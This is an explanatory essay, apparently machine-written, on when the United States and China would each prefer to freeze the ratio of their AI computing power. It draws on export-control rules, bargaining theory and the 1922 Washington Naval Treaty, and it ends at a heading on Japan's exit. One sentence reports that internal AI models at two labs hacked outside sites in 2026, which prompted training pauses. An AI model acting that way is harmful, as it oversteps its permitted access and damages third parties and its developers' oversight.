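# When the United States and China would each prefer to freeze the ratio of their AI computing power

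## What a freeze on the US–China compute ratio would fix

A freeze on the US–China compute ratio would be an agreement between the two governments to hold the relative size of their AI computing power at a set figure from a set date. No such agreement exists. The idea comes from a wider debate, which has intensified since the summer of 2026, over whether the two leading AI powers could limit or slow the technology together. Computing power is a natural thing to limit because few factories can make advanced chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas or lines of code. But any limit on both countries' totals also sets a ratio between them. The actual ratio changes over time, so a deal signed in 2027 would probably set a different ratio from one signed in 2030.

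### Counting compute

Compute is the processing power of the AI chips that developers use to train and run models. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, most often the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, counts as one, and a chip with half its rated processing power counts as 0.5. Other units work too, as long as both countries' chips are converted the same way. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the two countries' output in units of the newer Nvidia B300. Rated processing power leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, which also affect what a chip can do in practice, so a treaty would have to settle whether they count.

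A country's installed base is all the AI chips it has working at one time. Its yearly additions are the compute it gains in a year by making, buying, smuggling or renting chips. The US–China ratio can differ widely between the two measures. Feith cites estimates that US production in 2026 will be about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, the main Chinese designer, which gives a ratio between 43:1 and 111:1. The scenarios in Rhodium Group's December 2026 study, *Recursive Self-Denial*, compare the US installed base with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and their headline ratios range only from 3:1 to 17:1. These figures are compatible because Huawei's output omits what Chinese firms get from other makers or rent abroad, and an installed base includes chips from earlier years.

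Those older chips matter more than the pace of product launches suggests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, found that as of December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters still relied mainly on the H100's generation, although Nvidia had already moved on to the next.

If the United States has r units of compute for every Chinese unit, China's share of the two countries' combined compute is 1/(1 + r) and the American share is r/(1 + r).

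| Compute ratio (US to China) | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 to 1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 12 to 1 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| 17 to 1 | 5.6% | 94.4% |

Changes in the ratio can mislead. A fall from 5:1 to 3:1 raises China's share of the two countries' combined computing power by about 8 percentage points, while a fall from 17:1 to 12:1, which sounds bigger, raises it by only about 2.

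Both countries can keep adding computing power under a freeze. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 7 million H100-equivalents, China has 1 million, and the agreement lets each double its total every year. They would have 14 million and 2 million after one year, and 28 million and 4 million after two. China's share of the combined total would stay at one eighth, but the absolute gap would grow from 6 million to 24 million.

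The freeze constrains how new chips are split between the two countries. To stay at 7 to 1, the United States must add seven units for every one that China adds, after both have replaced whatever wears out. If they started with 7 million and 1 million units, and in the first year the United States added 7 million and China 2 million, the ratio would drop to 14 to 3, or about 4.7 to 1, and China's share would rise to nearly 18%. The new ratio always falls between the old ratio and the ratio of that year's additions, so a large existing stock slows the change but doesn't stop it.

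### Training limits, pauses and pacing

Three other proposals often come up in the same conversations, and none of them fixes the ratio.

A limit on single training runs caps the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. If the cap were 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach it in about three months, since each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Under the same cap, a country with 1 million H100s could train ten such models at once, while a country with 7 million could train seventy, and both could keep buying chips.

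A pause temporarily stops some kind of work, usually the training of more capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models in 2026 after internal models had hacked outside sites, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Chip factories kept running during those pauses. If both countries observed a long pause, the compute ratio could change considerably by the end of it, unless the agreement also covered hardware.

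"Pacing" is the vaguest of the three. IFP proposes defining it as identifying which kinds of automated AI research (AI systems working to improve AI) carry severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and steering compute and staff towards applications or safety work once those thresholds are passed. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, and total compute could keep rising.

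A freeze would not fix how good each side's AI is, either. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors, China as ahead in energy, and the two as level in AI models. If the rating for models is right, the two sides have so far built roughly equal models despite a large difference in chips. Either side could also gain under a freeze by getting more out of each chip.

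### Who makes the chips, and what export controls restrict

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML that project circuit patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. China is building its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory. The Chinese chain is weaker at nearly every link. SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced machines because the Dutch government has withheld export licences for them since 2019. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* says firms from the United States and its allies have a decisive advantage in both chipmaking machinery and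 plants.

Export controls are the US and allied rules meant to keep it that way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the American ones and has expanded them unevenly since October 2022, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them, HBM and, most recently, rented compute. In January 2026, however, BIS eased its policy on Nvidia's H200, an upgraded H100, and began to consider exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this a notable recalibration.

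The rule on rented compute took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies, and it narrows Chinese designers' access to foreign chip factories.

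Any freeze would have to specify which country a chip counts toward if it sits in Malaysia, belongs to an American company and is used by a Chinese one. For the purposes of this rule, BIS goes by where the customer is headquartered. Rhodium Group does something similar when it counts the compute available to Chinese firms. In the example of 7 million and 1 million, suppose that Chinese firms rent half a million of the American chips. The ratio is 7 to 1 if chips are counted by owner, but 6.5 to 1.5, or 4.3 to 1, if they are counted by user, which raises China's share from 12.5% to almost 19%.

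The controls also let the United States partly decide how fast China's compute grows. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. Approving sales of one Nvidia chip, the B30A, would cut that to less than 4 times.

### Why one date cannot suit both

The US and Chinese shares of their combined computing power always add up to 100%, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Suppose both governments expect a ratio of 7 to 1 in the US's favor to become 3 to 1 within four years. A freeze now would hold China's share at 12.5%, while a freeze in four years would hold it at 25%. On share alone, Beijing would prefer to wait and Washington would prefer to sign at once. If both expected the ratio to widen to 12 to 1, Washington would prefer to wait and Beijing would prefer to sign at once. The same date can suit both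 only if they expect the ratio to stay the same, disagree about how it will change, or care about something besides share. Waiting has its own dangers, so a rule for choosing a date has to weigh those against the expected change in share.

It is not settled which side is gaining. In Rhodium Group's scenario of looser, more transactional US controls, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1, depending on how well China expands its own chip production. With strict enforcement, it reaches 12 to 1 in 2027, then either climbs to 17 to 1 or drops to 5 to 1, again depending on Chinese production. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is more likely than either. Still, they show why two competent governments might study the same chip industry and prefer different dates for a freeze.

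Freezing the ratio at 7 to 1 would also make China's second place explicit. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The September visit produced their main agreement on AI so far, in which both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On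 AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council uses "AI".

These talks have not covered chips. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, but the proposal left out export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). In November, he described a dialogue that would cover methods of testing models and communication about serious incidents, but that carries no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The rule on rented compute, which Bessent's department helped write, took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always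 be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The pressure to go further has come mostly from the AI companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown. Bessent responded that month, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a post, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked for talks to separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition. A compute ratio would be hard to classify as either, since it measures competitive position but would be included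 in a treaty on safety grounds.

Neither government appears to have proposed a fixed compute ratio in public. Either could have raised the idea privately without leaving a record, but the published terms of the dialogue contain nothing close to it. Even IFP's 23 recommendations for managing automated AI research, which include joint guidelines with China, also include measures to extend the American lead. The closest proposal is in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which suggests that Washington maintain a "fixed, favorable compute advantage" by pegging the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own. That would be an American export policy, which Washington could adopt or drop without Beijing's agreement.

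## Deriving a state's preferred moment from its expected share

Political scientists have long studied what states do when they expect to grow stronger or weaker than a rival. Most of this work is about war, because a declining state may want to fight while it can still win. Its conclusions don't apply directly to a compute freeze, because both governments would have to sign one. But we can use its reasoning about timing to build a simple rule for when a state should stop waiting and sign.

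### Rising and declining states

Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, starts from uneven growth. As Chadefaux (2011) summarises it in *Bargaining over power*, industrialisation can change the distribution of power faster than the international order adjusts, and the mismatch leads to tension. Theorists in this tradition focus most on the time when the rising state draws level with the leading one.

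Kim and Morrow doubt that reaching parity matters so much. If both states can foresee the shift, the rising one should ask for better terms at every stage and the other should grant them, so grievances would not accumulate. They argue that a predictable shift should have the same effect whether the rising state reaches 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's capabilities. If they are right, an expected change in compute shares could affect the negotiations even if neither government expected China to approach half the total.

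Stephen Van Evera, of MIT, looks at such shifts mainly from the declining side. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state is stronger than it expects to be later. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that such windows make the declining state hurry to settle disputes before its power wanes. They also give it less reason to believe the rising state's promises, which that state can break once it is stronger. The state that most wants a quick treaty therefore also has the most reason to doubt that the treaty will be kept. Van Evera's examples of hurry wrecking talks include the Soviet Union's negotiations with Finland in 1939.

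Van Evera also thinks that leaders see windows far more often than windows exist, and he makes the same point about most other military causes of war in *Causes of War*. Richard Ned Lebow raised a related doubt in the title of his 1984 article, "Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?" Van Evera's doubt matters more for a freeze, because a government picks its date according to the share it expects, which may be far from the share it would actually get.

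### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states should always be able to divide what they are fighting over in a way that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to do so. One reason is that when power is shifting, the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. This is called a commitment problem.

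Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are dividing something worth 1 a year. With a discount rate of about 5%, the whole future stream is worth 20. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance from next year on, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 2. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10. To avoid a war, the rising state offers it the full 1 this year. Next year the rising state will offer only enough to prevent a war, which by then is 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8 to the declining state, less than the 10 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

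Both states would have preferred a permanent split that gave the declining state, say, 60% of the stream. But both know that the rising state would reopen the split a year later. Neither has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. Fearon writes that the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" afterwards.

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised this to any setting where two sides divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use force to "lock in" a share at some cost. Bargaining fails when the shift in what they can lock in, from one period to the next, is larger than the surplus they preserve by not fighting. For very patient states, this gives a simple condition. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, peace breaks down when

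Δ × (1 − d) > d.

The shift has to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but a shift of a little over 5 points is enough if war would destroy only a twentieth. Because Powell's condition compares one period with the next, a large shift that takes twenty years can be less dangerous than a smaller one that takes two years.

A compute freeze would also lock in a share, but neither side can impose one alone. A declining state would therefore have the motive Powell describes, but could act on it alone only through sabotage or force. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. For both governments, that risk is one of the disadvantages of going without an agreement.

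### Why lasting deals can be slow to reach

A second argument predicts delay even when neither state's share is changing. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that must choose between two possible deals. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one, so both hold out, hoping the other will give in first.

Earlier theorists had stressed that states keep agreements more readily when they care about the future. Fearon accepted this and pointed out a side effect. The longer a deal will last, the more it is worth to get the better version. And a state that values next year almost as much as this year loses little by conceding a year later. If the two don't settle at once, the expected delay is

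(x − y) / (i × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the gap between the two deals as a fraction of the whole prize, i is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each side loses per year without a deal.

Suppose one deal would give the weaker state 12.5% of the total and the other would give it 50%, and each side loses a tenth of the prize's yearly value by going without a deal. The formula gives a delay of 2.3 years at a discount rate of 20%, and 9.1 years at 5%. If the loss from having no deal were ten times larger, the delay at 5% would fall to 2.9 years.

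These figures come from the model's least efficient outcomes, and real negotiators may do better. In a version where neither side knows how much the delay is hurting the other, each can hold out to show that it can withstand the delay, and the average delay is about 1/i, or about 20 years when i is 5%. The model also implies that states will agree faster on short deals than on long ones. Fearon offers only rough evidence for this. Border disputes, where any settlement should last, often continue for decades, while governments quickly agree to support a currency together. But Fearon acknowledges that these two kinds of deal differ in many other ways.

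Fearon's best illustration is a memo that John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote in June 1955. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought military potential gave the United States great bargaining power, and that "this is a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive and expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first.

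### A rule for when to stop waiting

None of these papers gives a formula for the best date to freeze a ratio that is changing. The following rule illustrates how such a formula might work. Its only inputs are the share a state expects to have and the yearly risk of waiting.

Let s(T) be the share that a state expects to hold T years from now. Assume that the state values every percentage point equally. Until the freeze, it faces a yearly risk h of an AI disaster, a war or some other event that makes its share worthless. Once the freeze begins, the risk ends and the state keeps the share it has.

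The chance of reaching year T without a disaster is e^(−hT), so the expected value of freezing in year T is

E(T) = s(T) × e^(−hT).

To find out whether a little more delay would help, differentiate with respect to T:

E′(T) = e^(−hT) × [s′(T) − h × s(T)].

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. Delay helps as long as s′(T) is greater than h × s(T). Dividing both sides by s(T) gives the rule:

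wait while s′(T) / s(T) > h.

The left side is the yearly growth of the share in per cent, not in percentage points. A state that goes from 10% of the total to 11% has increased its share by 10%, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 10% for that increase, whereas going from 80% to 81% increases the share by only 1.25%. A state whose share is shrinking should sign at once, even if waiting carries no risk.

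Impatience affects a state's preferred moment only through benefits that begin with the freeze itself, such as relief from the expense of racing. Those give the state an extra reason to sign early. Chips, by contrast, are useful every year, both before and after a freeze, so a state that waits still benefits from the chips it has. With a discount rate of i, a permanent share s is worth s/i. A short delay raises that value by s′/i per year and puts it at risk at a rate of h × s/i per year, so i cancels out when the two are compared.

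In a worked example, a smaller state has 12.5% of the total and expects its share to grow by 20% in the first year, 15% in the second, 10% in the third, 5% in the fourth and not at all after that. The larger state holds the rest, and both face a yearly risk of 8%.

| Freeze after | Chance of no disaster | Smaller state's share | Expected value to smaller state | Expected value to larger state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
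| 0 years | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| 1 year | 92.0% | 15.0% | 13.8 | 78.2 |
| 2 years | 84.6% | 17.3% | 14.6 | 70.0 |
| 3 years | 77.9% | 19.0% | 14.8 | 63.1 |
| 4 years | 71.6% | 19.9% | 14.3 | 57.4 |
| 5 years | 65.9% | 19.9% | 13.1 | 52.8 |

The smaller state does best by freezing after three years. Its share grows by 10% in the third year, which is more than the risk, and by only 5% in the fourth. The larger state would rather freeze immediately.

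The smaller state's best date depends heavily on the annual risk. At 3% it would wait four years, at 12% it would wait two, and at 20% it would sign now. But it loses little by missing that date slightly. Freezing after two years instead of three lowers its expected value from 14.8 to 14.6 and raises the larger state's from 63 to 70. A modest concession on something else could probably make up for the smaller state's loss.

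The rule can mislead if a share will first fall and then rise. Suppose the smaller state expects to slip from 12.5% to 10% over two years and then climb to 25% by the sixth. Under the rule, it should sign now because its share is shrinking. But at a risk of 8% a year, a freeze in year six is worth 25 × 0.606, or 15.2, which is more than the 12.5 it would get by signing now. At 12% a year, the later freeze is worth only 11.6, so signing now is better. Whenever growth might speed up later, a government has to compare whole paths, not just next year's change.

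A dominant state also has a limit on how long it can sensibly wait, even if it is pulling further ahead. A state with an 87.5% share can increase it by at most a seventh. At a yearly risk of 3%, waiting more than four and a half years would leave it with a lower expected share than freezing immediately, even if its rival's share had dropped to zero by then.

### Changing the assumptions

The assumption that every percentage point has the same value is the easiest to doubt. If v(s) stands for whatever value a state puts on a share s, the general rule is to wait while

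s′ × v′(s) / v(s) > h.

A state might care mostly about having enough compute for its own economy, so that each extra percentage point of share is worth less to it than the one before. If the value it gets rises with the square root of its share, the share has to grow twice as fast as the risk to justify waiting.

A state might instead care about the ratio of its compute to its rival's. Then v(s) = s / (1 − s), and the state should wait while its share grows faster than h × (1 − s). In the worked example, this lowers the required growth rate from 8% to 7% for a state with an eighth of the total, and from 8% to 1% for a state with seven eighths. A leading state that cares about the ratio may therefore wait for a bigger lead when one that cares about its share would prefer to freeze.

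Thresholds change the answer more drastically. Suppose the smaller state believes that it needs at least 18% of the total to keep up with the best models, and that anything less is worthless. In the worked example, it passes 18% during the third year. It will refuse every earlier freeze at the current ratio, no matter how high the risk, because it believes it would lose nothing by refusing. The larger state might also have a threshold. If it thinks it is safe only with 85% or more, no ratio can satisfy both states, since 18 and 85 add up to more than 100. It is uncertain whether such thresholds exist for compute, but a government that believes in one will negotiate as if it exists.

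Then there is the damage that a catastrophe would do beyond making a state's share worthless. If that extra damage is D, measured in the same units as the share, the expected value becomes s(T) × e^(−hT) − D × (1 − e^(−hT)). Differentiating as before gives a new rule, which is to wait while

s′ / s > h × (1 + D / s).

Suppose each state would lose as much in a catastrophe as the entire prize is worth, so that D equals 1. The bar for waiting is then 2.1 times h for a state with a share of seven eighths and nine times h for a state with a share of one eighth. At a yearly risk of 1%, the second state's share would have to grow by more than 9% a year to justify waiting. So the state with the smaller share, which usually has more room to grow, also has the stronger reason to stop waiting if it believes a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally.

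This derivation assumes that a freeze ends the danger. Freezing the ratio alone would not do that, since both countries could keep adding computing power. If a yearly risk k remains after the freeze, the same steps show that a state should wait while its share grows faster than h − k, the amount by which the freeze reduces the yearly risk. If the freeze did not reduce the risk, a state should wait as long as its share was growing at all. A government that wants its rival to sign early would therefore have to show that the agreement reduces the risk.

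Finally, the freeze may not last, in which case a rising state's loss from signing depends on what happens to its growth in the meantime. Suppose the smaller state in the worked example signs a freeze that begins today and collapses after two years. If it kept building chip factories during the freeze, it might jump straight to the 17.3% it would have had anyway, having given up very little and avoided two years of risk. But if the freeze also stopped the factories, the state starts again from 12.5%, two years late. The larger state, by contrast, gains most from a freeze that lasts and covers factories as well as chips.

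### Could better terms make up for an early date?

The two sides could agree to a ratio other than the one that holds on the day they sign. The waiting rule assumes they can't, and a good negotiator would challenge that assumption immediately.

In the worked example, if both states wait three years, the smaller can expect a share of 14.8% and the larger 63.1%. These add up to 77.9%, and the remaining 22.1% is the chance of disaster in the meantime. If they signed today, they would avoid that risk and could divide the 22.1% between them, so any freeze that gave the smaller state between 14.8% and 36.9% would leave both better off than waiting. They could also agree on a schedule that started the smaller state at 12.5% and raised its share each year along the path both expect. The smaller state would get its growth without the risk, so it would have no reason to delay.

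Bargaining theory supports this. The standard models predict an immediate agreement when two sides know each other's interests and can divide the prize in any proportion, as Fearon acknowledges in his 1998 article. In his 1995 article, he argues similarly that a rising state may benefit from giving up some of its future strength if that removes its rival's reason to attack. He sees an example in the old European custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed others matching gains.

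Chadefaux proved the idea in a model where two states bargain over both territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. If they can bargain only over territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war. If they can also bargain over military resources, war never happens, however large or fast the shift, because the rising state can hand over resources now to reduce what it can demand later. Chadefaux points out that states do negotiate about power itself, for instance when they limit missiles or create demilitarised zones. Another example is France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops back ten kilometres from the German border, but Germany declared war on France four days later.

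Chadefaux's result seems well suited to a freeze on compute, which is an agreement about power itself, but there are several reasons to think it applies only in part. If it applied fully, the two governments would argue about the size of the shares and hardly at all about the date.

### Why the date still matters

The first difficulty, which Fearon and Powell identified, is that a schedule of rising shares relies on promises that a state may not want to keep when the time comes. In year four, the larger state would have to hold back its own growth or let its rival buy more chips, when it might prefer to do neither. The smaller state would have to stop at its agreed figure even if it could easily go further by then. In Chadefaux's model, the states avoid this problem by transferring resources now, and the recipient still has them in the next round. But chips wear out and become obsolete within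 a few years, so dividing today's chips does little to determine the balance in 2031 unless the agreement also covers the factories that will make their replacements.

Chadefaux's basic model also assumes that military resources are useful only for fighting. Compute is also used for business and research, so a state that gives some up loses some of those benefits immediately. Chadefaux lists other reasons bargaining over power can fail, including third parties, domestic politics, and one side caring more about the future than the other does. Third parties and domestic politics are plainly present here, and the third parties include Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, where much of the chip supply chain is located.

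Threats can also change in strength. Suppose a state cannot credibly threaten today to punish its rival for building up, but expects to be able to in a few years. The rival can build safely until then, and it knows that any concessions it gets for restraint may stop once the threat is credible. It may therefore build now, even though a lasting deal would have suited both states. If the threat were always credible, or never credible, the rival would not have this reason to hurry.

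Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, modelled rivals who don't know when a new weapon will spread, and found that their decisions depend on the shift in power they expect rather than the one that occurs. They argue that the United States did little to protect its nuclear monopoly after 1945 partly because it expected the Soviet Union, which first tested a bomb in 1949, to take a long time to build one.

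The worked example shows how far apart two forecasts have to be to block a deal. With an 8% yearly risk and a three-year wait, each side should accept any share today that is at least 77.9% of what it expects to hold in three years, so some division is acceptable to both unless their expected shares add up to more than 128%. They would, for example, if the smaller state expected 35% and the larger 95%. If both put the yearly risk at only 2%, the limit falls to about 106%, and forecasts of 20% and 88% are enough to block a deal. So the less danger the two governments see in waiting, the more closely they have to agree about the chip industry. Similarly, Fearon notes that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 100%.

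Secrecy makes such gaps harder to close. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than from economic growth that nobody chose. In their model, peace holds when each side can see the other's investments perfectly, because the threat of a preventive war deters a sudden build-up. When a state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to present its rival with a completed build-up, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of one. Governments negotiating over compute would face a milder version of this problem. If one suspects the other of hiding chips or a factory, it can't tell whether a proposed schedule is generous or a trick.

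Even with good information and firm commitments, the two sides might still settle on the current ratio because they had no other number that both could defend. Negotiators often choose a figure that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. The current ratio stands out because it describes what each side already has. A figure such as 22% for China would have to come from a forecast, and each government would have to explain to its own officials and public why it accepted that forecast. Fearon suggests that the effort of justifying a position at home is one reason states don't make a smooth series of small offers, as two people haggling over a car would.

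A focal point can speed up an agreement, as Fearon also notes, but only if there is just one. Here the obvious alternative to the current ratio is equality. If those were the only two ratios under discussion, the talks would resemble the contest of endurance in Fearon's model, with a very wide gap between the two deals. If equality were ruled out and only the current ratio remained, the waiting rule would apply in full, because the two states would be bargaining only over the date.

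The two governments would be less drawn to the current ratio if nobody could say exactly what it is. The ratio depends partly on whether inspectors count chips by owner or by user. A government can defend a choice of counting method at home more easily than an openly negotiated concession, so a dispute over definitions could give both sides some of the flexibility on shares that they would find hard to admit to.

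## Testing the rule on past arms freezes

Under the waiting rule, a state should refuse a freeze as long as its share is growing faster each year than the risk of going without one. Rivals signed freezes on battleships in 1922 and on nuclear missiles in 1972, but the state that was behind refused a missile freeze in 1964 and again in 2019–20.

These four cases can show whether governments behaved as if expected shares mattered, and what else influenced them. They cannot prove the rule, because there are only four and they were chosen for their resemblance to a compute freeze. Also, no government involved is known to have written down an estimate of the yearly risk, so anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by supposing that the government thought the risk was low.

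### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning or building new battleships and battle cruisers. On 12 November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they all stop (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). Under his proposal, the three navies would scrap the ships they were building, start no more for ten years, and keep roughly their existing relative strength. The United States would give up 15 unfinished ships on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

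The five powers at the naval talks signed a treaty in February 1922. The official text, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), set these limits:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
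| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

It is hard to say which country was rising. If the three largest navies had kept the ships the treaty let them keep and also finished those already under construction, the US share of their combined tonnage would have risen from 36% to 46%, based on the figures in the treaty and in Hughes's proposal. If the ships had been ready by 1926, the US share would have grown by about 5% a year, and Washington should have waited unless it thought the yearly risk was higher than that.

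But Japan also planned eight ships that it had not started. Thomas Buckley, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), cites an estimate that if all three countries had completed their programmes, the ratio in 1928 would have been 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan. The United States would then have had only a third of the total.

British leaders acted as if the first forecast was right. According to John Maurer's chapter in the same book, Prime Minister David Lloyd George pressed the Americans for a naval limit at the Paris peace talks in 1919, and sent Lord Grey to Washington later that year to try again. Britain also cancelled three large ships, hoping that the United States would slow down in return. For two years Britain, the declining naval power, sought a limit, but the United States, the rising one, kept building, as the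 rule predicts.

### Why the United States stopped

By 1921 Congress seemed unlikely to pay for the ships. Americans wanted lower taxes after the war. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Senator William Borah tried to stop battleship construction by cutting the navy's funds. Congress also passed his resolution calling for a conference. Buckley thinks President Warren Harding's administration was right to conclude that neither Congress nor the public would support finishing the fleet and fortifying the Pacific islands.

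The same tonnages show roughly how much this doubt mattered. If Congress had refused to pay while Britain and Japan finished the ships they had under way, the US share would have dropped to 28%, compared with 38% under the treaty. A government that cared only about its share should have preferred the treaty unless it thought Congress was more than about 60% likely to pay. The true threshold was probably lower, since Britain and Japan were short of money too.

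Harding hoped to use the offer whether or not it succeeded, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. He still wanted the navy's six new battle cruisers. Henry Cabot Lodge, a senior senator in the American delegation, expected Britain and Japan to refuse, which would put the blame on them and let Harding go back to Congress for the money. Harding told a friendly journalist that if the others wouldn't agree, the United States would race them.

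Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington*, argues that the treaty mostly ratified decisions the three governments had already made for financial reasons. Since 1919, for example, Britain had based its military budgets on the assumption that it would not fight a major war for ten years. Maurer disagrees, pointing out that most participants expected the United States to finish its ships under any deal, and that Britain had resigned itself to building at least eight new ones in response.

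Maurer's evidence is better on the size of the cuts, and Costlow's is better on why all three governments agreed to negotiate. Congress later declined to fund even the navy that the treaty allowed, which suggests that Harding's doubts were sound. But Costlow notes that Congress did so partly because it expected further treaties to make new ships a waste of money, so its behaviour after 1922 doesn't show what it would have done without a treaty.

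### Why Japan accepted three-fifths

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength for years. Its planners believed that the US fleet needed an advantage of at least three to two to cross the Pacific and win, as Sadao Asada explains in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's book. They saw 70% as a threshold because the Americans would fall just short of that advantage at 10 to 7 but would have it at 10 to 6.

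Two things got the negotiators past it. The first was the strain on Japan's budget. Japan's naval budget had risen from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all national spending, and the economy was shrinking. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who had designed the building programme, no longer believed that Japan could complete it. During the talks, naval leaders in Tokyo told him to accept less than 70% if he had to, because "the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically" (quoted in Costlow). On paper, the programme would have brought Japan to nine-tenths of American strength, but Katō expected Japan to fall behind and signed early.

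The second was a concession outside the ratio. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including American-held Guam and the Philippines. Without stronger bases there, the US fleet would need more than a three-to-two advantage to fight near Japan, so a 60% ratio became safer for Japan. Hughes gave up little, since he doubted that Congress would pay for the bases.

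The ratio was also generous to Japan by one measure. In a telegram that the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes wrote that if each side stopped where it was, counting partly built ships in proportion to their progress, the ratio would be nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6. Hughes was arguing for his own proposal, and his choice of what to count favoured the country with the most work in progress. The historian John D. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), treats the 10-to-6 ratio as a case of states using arms control to gain an advantage.

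### Why Japan left

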